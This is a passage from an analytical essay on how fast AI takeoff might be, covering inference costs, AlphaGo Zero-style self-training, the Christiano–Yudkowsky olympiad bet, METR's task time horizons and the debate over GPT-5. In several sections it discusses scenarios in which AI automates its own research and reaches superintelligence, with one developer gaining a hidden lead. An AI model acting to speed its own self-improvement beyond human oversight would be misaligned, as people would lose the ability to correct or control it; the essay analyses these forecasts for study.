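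Even at its expensive setting, o3 was fast. It used 57 million tokens on each puzzle and finished in under 14 minutes. One commenter on the takeoff post estimated that a person's thinking comes to about a million tokens a month, which would make 57 million tokens nearly five years of thought. Paying $4,560 was very poor value for a puzzle people can do for $5, but a rich company might gladly pay that for a same-day answer to a problem that really did need years of thought.

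Other commenters questioned whether extra thinking can substitute for a better model. The post had suggested testing GPT-4 with a hundred times the computing power per answer to find out what a larger GPT-5 could do. If this worked, developers could discover dangerous abilities in a model they already knew how to control, before training its successor. A critic replied that no amount of computing power would get GPT-2 through the AIME. Another thought that a person who has failed to solve a problem in twenty years is unlikely to solve it in forty, even if someone more able needs only a month. Forethought also noted that many methods of using extra computation reach a plateau. The next model may then still be able to do things that the old one could not, however much computation it used.

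### Using expensive answers to train the next model

The most serious objection came from the essayist Gwern, who argued in a reply to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 eventually solves a problem, the developer can cut the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains, so that the new model reaches the answer with less searching. On this view, if serving customers costs a thousand times more, the developer has a reason to keep the model in the laboratory and go on training.

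Forethought uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without records of human games, to show how far such a process can go. DeepMind started with a network that suggested moves by something like intuition. Adding a search through thousands of possible continuations made it play much better, but each move took more computation. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search would choose, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. Searching with the improved network produced even better moves, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

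| AlphaGo Zero | Result |
|---|---|
| After 36 hours | Stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| After 72 hours | Beat that version by 100 games to 0 |
| After 40 days, with search | Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for the earlier version |
| After 40 days, without search | Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional |

The last row is a problem for the argument that expensive answers slow takeoff. DeepMind used an enormous amount of computation for search during training, but the final network could play at a professional level without any search. If the same cycle works for general reasoning, the high cost of running the first powerful model lasts only until its developer has trained a cheaper one. Forethought adds that outsiders might not see the intermediate models, so the change would seem more abrupt to the public when the company released a model.

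Nobody knew in early 2025 whether the cycle would work outside games. A Go program gets a reliable signal from every game because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but an essay or a research plan does not come with a score. Forethought believed the process might stop early or take years of engineering to get working, and Gwern acknowledged that reasoning training might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once before ordinary progress resumes. Reasoning models therefore made both gradual and sudden takeoff easier to picture. Which is more likely depends on whether developers mainly sell the extra computation or mainly use it for training, and on how much that training can achieve.

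### DeepSeek's R1 and the lead of the largest companies

In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Gwern noted that it sold for about a twentieth of o1's price. For accelerationists, R1 is evidence that no developer can get far ahead of the others. If a smaller rival can reproduce a new method within months, a sudden takeover by one company looks less likely, and a pause by the leading companies looks less likely to hold everyone back.

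R1 is good evidence that the method was easy to copy. It also weakens the case that expensive answers would slow takeoff, because it showed how far their cost could be cut. But it measures the gap between companies at the speed of research in 2024, and a short gap is reassuring only if progress during it is modest. If AI later makes research ten times faster, a company four months ahead will have a lead equal to forty months of progress at the old speed.

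Gwern also doubted that DeepSeek would overtake the American companies. The month R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on computing infrastructure, while people associated DeepSeek with a training budget of about $6 million. If progress depends on running models for a long time to produce training data, a shortage of chips could become a bigger handicap than before. Public comparisons also omit whatever the leading companies have not released. R1 is therefore evidence against a lasting monopoly on published methods, but it is much weaker evidence about a company that does not release its best model.

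### The terms of the olympiad bet

Reasoning models also settled the one disagreement with a deadline that Christiano and Yudkowsky had found in 2021. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best school-age mathematicians get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. Each problem is worth seven points, and the score needed for gold varies each year.

Yudkowsky had put the chance that AI would be capable of gold by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more. Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, because four complete solutions are sometimes enough for gold and the easier problems might suit a machine. In February 2022, Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the final terms:

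| Event at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold within the time limits | 8% | 16% |
| Such an AI solves the hardest problem, usually the sixth | 4% | No separate figure |

Christiano gave a bronze or silver medal around a 20 per cent chance and said neither would change his view. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky what Christiano called one bit of "epistemic credit", with no money at stake.

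Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would produce a likelihood ratio of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. An observer who had trusted the two equally should then trust Yudkowsky's forecasts two to one. Without a gold medal, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit. A gold medal would count against Christiano more than its absence would count for him, but he also thought a gold medal much less likely.

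A commenter objected that doubling somebody's credibility over one such question was far too much, since neither man had studied it for long. Christiano largely agreed, moving the suggestion to a footnote and saying it would be reasonable not to update much. The result was also a poor test of Yudkowsky's view in particular, because people could take his side of the bet for different reasons. Another commenter would have done so, and thought that most people working in deep learning would put the probability above 16 per cent. One reader put it at 30 per cent, based on little more than intuition.

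### From a 30 to a 50 per cent chance of sudden takeoff

People who cite the bet as evidence about takeoff are usually thinking of Christiano's statement that a gold medal might move him from a 30 per cent chance of hard, or sudden, takeoff to 50 per cent. The 30 per cent matches the chance he gave at the time to sudden takeoff as defined by his own economic test. He gave only a 10 to 20 per cent chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

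Moving from 30 to 50 per cent raises the odds on sudden takeoff from 3/7 to 1. That implies a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3, so Christiano was treating a gold medal as about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff was going to be sudden as if it was going to be gradual.

Together with his overall 8 per cent, this gives the probability on each view. Let g be the chance of gold if takeoff will be gradual, so that the chance if it will be sudden is 7g/3. Then:

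0.7 × g + 0.3 × 7g/3 = 0.08

The left-hand side simplifies to 1.4g, so g is about 5.7 per cent and the chance on the sudden view is about 13.3 per cent. Without a gold medal, his probability of sudden takeoff should then also have fallen, but only from 30 to about 28 per cent.

The earlier ratio of 2 compares how well two people forecast a mathematics contest, while this ratio of 7/3 compares two kinds of takeoff, using Christiano's judgement alone. Multiplying them would count the same medal as evidence twice.

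His reason for the second update was that a gold medal would suggest takeoff depends on social facts and engineering effort rather than slow, smooth improvement with scale. AI might then make a large advance whenever somebody decided to work hard on the right problem. But he warned in the same post that the bet provided little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because investment in proving theorems had historically been low and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. The two men had looked for questions that tested these points more directly but had not found one they could agree to bet on.

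He also thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds. Someone could accept this forecast about when transformative AI will arrive without expecting takeoff to be any more sudden.

### The result in July 2025

Google had come close in 2024, when its system scored 28 out of 42, enough for silver, but took longer than the rules allow. Before the next contest, Christiano wrote in the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would accept a result only if the AI ran within the time limits, its developers did not change it after seeing the problems, and they did not make a hundred full attempts and report the best. He would normally accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also said that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years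 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced a score of 35 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), exactly the threshold for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth (*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Prediction market prices had implied that an AI gold medal that year was unlikely. IMO graders marked Google's answers, and the IMO's president confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs and required them to agree.

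The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between the AI systems and the students. He pointed out that a team could score much better if its leader gave it hints or more time, or chose the best of several solutions. A company might also keep quiet if its model failed. These are good reasons not to rank the companies by their announcements, but they matter less for the bet, because only one system had to succeed and Google's result was officially graded.

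Christiano had not expected to lose to general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said his main concern had been that a more traditional theorem-proving program would win in a year with easy problems and a low threshold. OpenAI said that its model was not specific to the olympiad and that it had found ways to train on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Google, however, gave its model earlier solutions and some general advice about olympiad problems. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025. OpenAI had already reported a score of 95 per cent for the full version of o1 in September 2024.

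The medal is weaker evidence about the speed of progress than it might seem. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), AI systems had already solved problems as hard as the five they got right. Google had announced in May that a version of its Gemini model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad. The sixth IMO problem was much harder, and failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. If the organisers had chosen a slightly harder fifth problem, the same models might have missed gold and the bet would have gone the other way.

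How the companies won also matters for Christiano's reason for expecting a more sudden takeoff. Noam Brown of OpenAI described a small team pursuing an idea that few people believed in, which sounds like the kind of leap Yudkowsky had in mind. But that team worked inside one of the best-funded AI companies, with a model that had cost a great deal to develop. Google got the same score with a somewhat different approach. Two large competitors reaching the same result together looks more like progress in a crowded industry than a breakthrough in a neglected field, so the medal seems to favour sudden takeoff by less than 7/3.

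### What changed afterwards

Christiano accepted that he had lost, and a commenter under his original post reported that the market had resolved to "yes" with his confirmation. Conceding the bet required only that an AI had won gold. The comment gives no new probability of sudden takeoff, so it does not show that he revised his estimate as he had said he would.

Christiano had said that if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would raise his estimate from 30 per cent, but by less than the full move to 50 per cent. That is what happened in 2025. He also raised his starting estimate to between 40 and 50 per cent for a separate reason, which was that steady growth in AI can fail his economic test. Applying the full ratio of 7/3 to that range would give 61 to 70 per cent, but he had set the ratio for a different starting point and a more decisive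 result.

The post contained no matching list of updates for Yudkowsky, so the medal improved his forecasting record without committing him to any change in his view of takeoff. In the comments, he had stressed that the bet came about only after he named several developments he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included world output doubling over four years before the world ended and somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. After the market resolved, one reader admitted losing track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

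## Task time horizons and the shape of the curve, from 2025

The olympiad bet tested whether AI would reach one milestone by a set date, not how fast it was improving. In March 2025, four months before the medal, the evaluation group METR had published a measure for comparing successive models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The paper's graph of time horizons became one of the best known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

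### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. METR timed skilled people on over 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Its researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks instead.

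Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes and a β close to 1. It should therefore complete about 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 11 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

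A one-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take a person. The model usually finishes them much faster. A developer cannot lengthen the horizon by stringing easy tasks together. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

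### From seven months to four

From GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 212 days, or seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues extended that trend and expected the horizon to reach one working month, or 167 hours, in about late 2029. Models released since the start of 2024 lay above the trend line, and on those alone the horizon doubled roughly every three months. But there were only six such models, and Kwa and colleagues had much less confidence in the faster trend. In a shorter account, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled between one and four times a year.

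Later models kept to the faster pace. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The new mix of tasks, rather than a change in AI, caused these drops. It lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

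The table also gives later readings for Claude Opus 4.6, reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Original suite | Enlarged suite | 95% range, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
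| o3 (April 2025) | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | — | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (measured by May 2026) | — | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The last two readings are close to the limit of what the suite can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". That September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in assessing conceptual arguments.

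METR published a further update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

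### Straight lines and bending ones

METR plots horizons on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount. The points lie close to a straight line, which METR described as a "steady exponential increase". Someone who expects gradual takeoff can point out that six years of very different models, including the first reasoning models, produced no obvious break in the line. On an ordinary scale, the same points stay near zero for years and then shoot up. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that the latest results had turned the dial "from feverish to panicked".

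Other forecasters thought the line would bend upwards. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a single year. The project's forecasters have called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, as Transformer notes. They fitted a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

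Kwa and colleagues had given an argument for such a curve. If an AI could do everything that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least 50 per cent, no task would be too long for it and its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. The argument doesn't establish when that would happen. Nor does an infinite horizon require superintelligence, since it means only that the AI can match people on tasks of any length half the time.

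The difference between the curves becomes enormous if they run for long enough. Going from one hour to one working month takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months, and at four months each it is 30. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter. The time needed for n doublings is then:

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

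This gives about 22 months for 7.4 doublings. As n increases, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The next table shows the horizon on each curve, starting from one hour.

| Months after a one-hour horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.9 hours |
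| 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | 10 hours |
| 18 | 5.9 hours | 23 hours | 51 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 64 hours | 415 hours |
| 36 | 35 hours | 512 hours | 3.8 million hours |

After a year, the last two columns differ by a factor of 1.3, which is less than METR's usual error range for a single model, about a factor of two in each direction. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, the 12-month row corresponds to Claude Opus 4.6. That model's range of 5.3 to 66 hours excludes the 3.3 hours that seven-month doublings would give, but easily includes both 8 and 10. By May 2026 the last two curves had reached about 13 and 22 hours, and the measurement for Mythos Preview fits either. The two curves separate clearly only beyond the point where METR's suite ran out of tasks.

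For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. That comparison ended before most of the faster growth, and before the stage at which Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might change. They expected that once horizons reached tens of hours, AI would automate a substantial part of AI research, which would speed up the growth from there to a month. The task suite measures horizons reliably only up to 16 hours.

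The recent speed-up could also have been a single change of pace. Developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long series of actions, and Kwa and colleagues noted that this might bring a one-time boost that fades once developers have made the easy gains. A lasting drop in the doubling time from seven months to four would look much like the start of a continuing decline. One of the paper's main authors, listing the measure's limitations in METR (2026), notes that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model depends heavily on this distinction. Changing the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on that parameter.

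*AI 2027* made one prediction that people could soon check, a curve for the 80 per cent horizon, which is the length of task a model completes four times in five. When tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's was 25 minutes, a commenter replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. The best models measured that autumn had 80 per cent horizons of about half an hour. METR later found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data could as much as double recent 80 per cent horizons, but even an hour would have been far short of four. This counts against the scenario's particular curve, though a curve that starts to bend later could still be right.

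The shape of the curve also depends on the unit, as it did with Go. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from models passing through this easier range. This effect can't explain the growth from one hour to five during 2025.

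Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that calling progress exponential, or one model a big leap, requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. AI capability has no such scale. Hours of human work do have a practical meaning, but doubling from one hour to two may not be the same achievement as doubling from one month to two.

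### Tasks, scoring and the 50 per cent mark

Most criticism of the graph concerns what it leaves out. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that tidy software tasks are probably what AI is best at. Companies have worked on coding more than on any other skill, because software can check the results, customers pay well for it and it helps with AI research. METR accepts that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Compared with those for software, horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

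METR answers that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, from lower starting points. If a field keeps pace with software, even a hundredfold gap is only 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. This delay matters for takeoff because it is roughly how long people would have between AI doing long software tasks and AI doing equally long tasks in the lagging field. They would have longer if that field improved more slowly.

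Automatic scoring is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict. Success rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which supports the trend. But no task in the suite was as messy as research, so the results don't establish whether the trend holds for research.

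The people METR timed were also new to each piece of software. On five real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the staff's. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

The data from inside OpenAI and Google that Naam used suggest a much larger gap. For the best model on 1 September 2026, benchmark scores imply an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its own work, and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Naam discusses the objection that some of the work may have been impossible. If a fifth of the requests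 were impossible, no model could have a meaningful 80 per cent horizon. That might explain why the internal horizons are short, but it would not by itself explain the slow growth.

Direct tests of real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could delay the point at which AI improves itself without much human help. The eventual takeoff could still be sudden, because in Davidson's model research speeds up most when AI takes over the last human tasks.

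A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for most uses. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying helps only with the last group. METR chose 50 per cent because benchmarks measure that horizon most precisely. Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. In the original paper, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50 per cent one but doubled at almost the same rate, every 213 days. The two have not always grown at the same rate since. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes.

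Part of that difference comes from the fitted curve. In its statistical review, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve has only one slope, so occasional failures on easy tasks make the whole curve fall more gently and reach 50 per cent at a longer task length. Errors in the human times also matter, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times from people who completed them. Correcting for such errors might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

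METR's main defence is that it set out to measure the rate of growth, and errors that affect every model alike leave that rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. It reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Those people would have finished sooner, making the longest tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons look slower.

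### Whether any model has jumped

Doublings can get faster without a discontinuity. Even the curve that reaches infinity in 40 months is smooth until that point. A single release could reasonably count as a jump if its time horizon were at least a year's growth above what the trend predicts, with an error range that excludes the trend. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, a year's growth is a factor of eight.

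Greenblatt had thought a fairly large jump was possible in 2025 because developers were greatly increasing reinforcement learning. He saw reasonable arguments that this could bring a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes on the task suite METR was then using. Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

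Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a sudden jump. Anthropic released it two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12. That rise would take about five months if the horizon doubled every four months, or nearly nine if it doubled every seven. Opus 4.6 was therefore between two and a half and six months ahead of schedule, compared with about ten years for AlphaZero by Christiano's own estimate. Cotra, who had joined METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought that much too conservative.

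Even that lead depends on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* had warned that a model could raise its horizon by getting a few of the longest tasks right, through luck or overfitting. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, about what it would have been if horizons had doubled every four months since Opus 4.5. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than a tenth. Most of Opus 4.6's drop came from four public machine-learning research tasks, on which it had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspected that the result mainly showed how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

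So no model on METR's graph has passed the test. The absence of a jump is mild evidence against the prediction that a new training method would produce one, but Yudkowsky had allowed for smooth progress right up to the threshold. The graph could not have shown a large jump after early 2026, because none of its tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. By that summer, a model that had jumped a year ahead of the trend and a model that had kept pace with it would both have scored near the top of the suite.

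## GPT-5 and the claim that rapid takeoff had been refuted, August 2025

GPT-5 was close to the trend line on METR's graph, but many people took its release on 7 August 2025 as a sign that AI progress was stalling. Two days later, a White House adviser wrote that people who had warned of a rapid takeoff had been wrong.

Expectations were high because 29 months had passed since GPT-4. OpenAI, in *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), called GPT-5 its smartest, fastest and most useful model yet. The same day, Goldman (2025) wrote a Fortune newsletter titled *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* Many in the industry had the same question, and within days the usual answer was that it would not.

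Part of the trouble was the launch, which affected what people thought they were judging. OpenAI sold several models under the name GPT-5 and used a program called a router to choose between them, but the router did not work at first. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, adds that OpenAI shut down its older models without warning and did not tell users which model was answering them. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, on the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz rated the version that reasons at length a substantial upgrade over o3, but thought the fast version was not much better than GPT-4o apart from its personality.

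The name also misled people, who had come to expect each new number to mean a much bigger model. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* describes GPT-5 as a refinement of earlier models. Altman explained that OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everybody who wanted to use it, so it aimed for a good model that was cheap to run. New Scientist took the modest gains as a sign of a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

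### Sacks's three observations

David Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces his post of 9 August, which began by saying that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He described these as predictions that the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening, because the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He praised the engineering and said the situation could change.

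In the prediction he described, AI first becomes able to do AI research, and only then does progress speed up and perhaps put one developer well ahead of the rest. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the same order, citing economic models in which AI agents automate AI research and many years of progress then fit into months. GPT-5 was a long way from automating AI research. Greenblatt thought AI research might start speeding up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time, but GPT-5's 80 per cent time horizon was only about 25 minutes. A working month is about 400 times as long, so the time horizon would have to double between eight and nine times to reach it.

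Similar benchmark scores do not contradict the sudden view, which included no forecast of how far apart developers would be before the threshold. Yudkowsky had allowed that the decisive system might come from outside the mainstream, in which case the gaps between the big companies would hardly matter. Christiano's argument favours close competition, since in a crowded industry somebody has usually already built a slightly worse version of any new system. If, for example, a gradualist would have given close competition in 2025 an 80 per cent chance and a proponent of sudden takeoff 60 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, which moves a reader from even odds to 57 per cent in favour of gradual takeoff.

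Sacks wrote that companies should not be able to overtake one another if one of them achieves rapid takeoff. If that is right, the fact that they were overtaking one another shows that none had achieved it by August 2025. This refutes only the prediction that takeoff would have begun by then, and even *AI 2027* put it about two years later. Someone who had given sudden takeoff a 3 per cent chance of happening before that month should now be very slightly less confident in the sudden view.

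The point about specialisation comes closest to something Yudkowsky had said. In 2023 he took GPT-4's odd mixture of strengths as a reason to expect AI to stay near human level for longer than he had pictured, and models that specialise in coding, mathematics or conversation fit that expectation. But an AI only has to be good at AI research to start improving itself, and much of that research is coding, so a model that specialises in coding could reach that point before a more rounded one.

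Sacks made a better argument further down his post. AI models, he said, could not set their own objectives, and people had to give them context, prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process. In Davidson's model, the tasks that people still have to do limit how fast research can go. If people remain necessary at every step, a runaway is impossible. Sacks's description was fair for AI in 2025, but he gave no reason to think it would stay true.

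### One dominant system and a fast takeoff

Much of the post was about who would control AI. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* took the post's main point to be that the fear of one model dominating the rest now looked far-fetched. Sacks welcomed the competition between five American companies, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, found it unclear which five he meant. Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI. Sacks thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship, and that several strong companies would make this harder.

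That may be a good reason to want competition, but it does not show how fast takeoff will be. Five companies could automate AI research in the same month, which would cause a sudden takeoff with five superintelligences. A single company could also stay ahead through a decade of slow growth.

Close competition does not guarantee a balance of power. Suppose the second company is three months behind the first. If getting from automated AI research to superintelligence takes three years, the two companies' takeoffs overlap for 33 months. If it takes one month, the first company finishes two months before the second begins. Anyone who infers a lasting balance of power from similar benchmark scores is therefore assuming that takeoff will be gradual.

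Benchmark scores also cover only the models that companies choose to show. Lovely argued that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to keep quiet about it and use it internally. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *GPT-5*, also on thezvi, asking why a company with an exceptional model for coding and research would hurry to give it to competitors. If they are right, public rankings could keep showing companies close together for some time after one had gained a large lead.

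### The replies, and what GPT-5 should be compared with

Writing on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen endorsed Sacks's post and found the replies to it rather unconvincing. He was pleased with GPT-5, but thought it did not suggest that the more extreme scenarios for AI, whether destructive or utopian, were correct, "quite the contrary". Cowen was right that a model on the existing trend is no evidence for sudden takeoff, but it is evidence against one only if people who expected sudden takeoff had expected more from AI in 2025. Some had, including Greenblatt, who afterwards moved his forecast for automated AI research to a later date but still expected progress to speed up after automation.

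Lovely, Mowshowitz and Transformer were mostly answering a different claim, that progress had slowed. Lovely argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, whereas in 2023 they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Against GPT-4 itself, the gain is large:

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text it can handle at once | 33,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |
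| Price of a million tokens | $37.50 | $3.44 |
| Composite of leading benchmarks, out of 100 | 25 | 69 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo, late 2023) | 65% |
| Time horizon | 5 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |

When Lovely asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks showed a slowdown, he named two, including HumanEval, on which GPT-3 scored zero, GPT-4 67 per cent and GPT-5 93.4 per cent. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but only 33 points were left to gain after GPT-4. Measured by failures, the second improvement was larger, since GPT-4 failed about a third as many problems as GPT-3, and GPT-5 failed a fifth as many as GPT-4.

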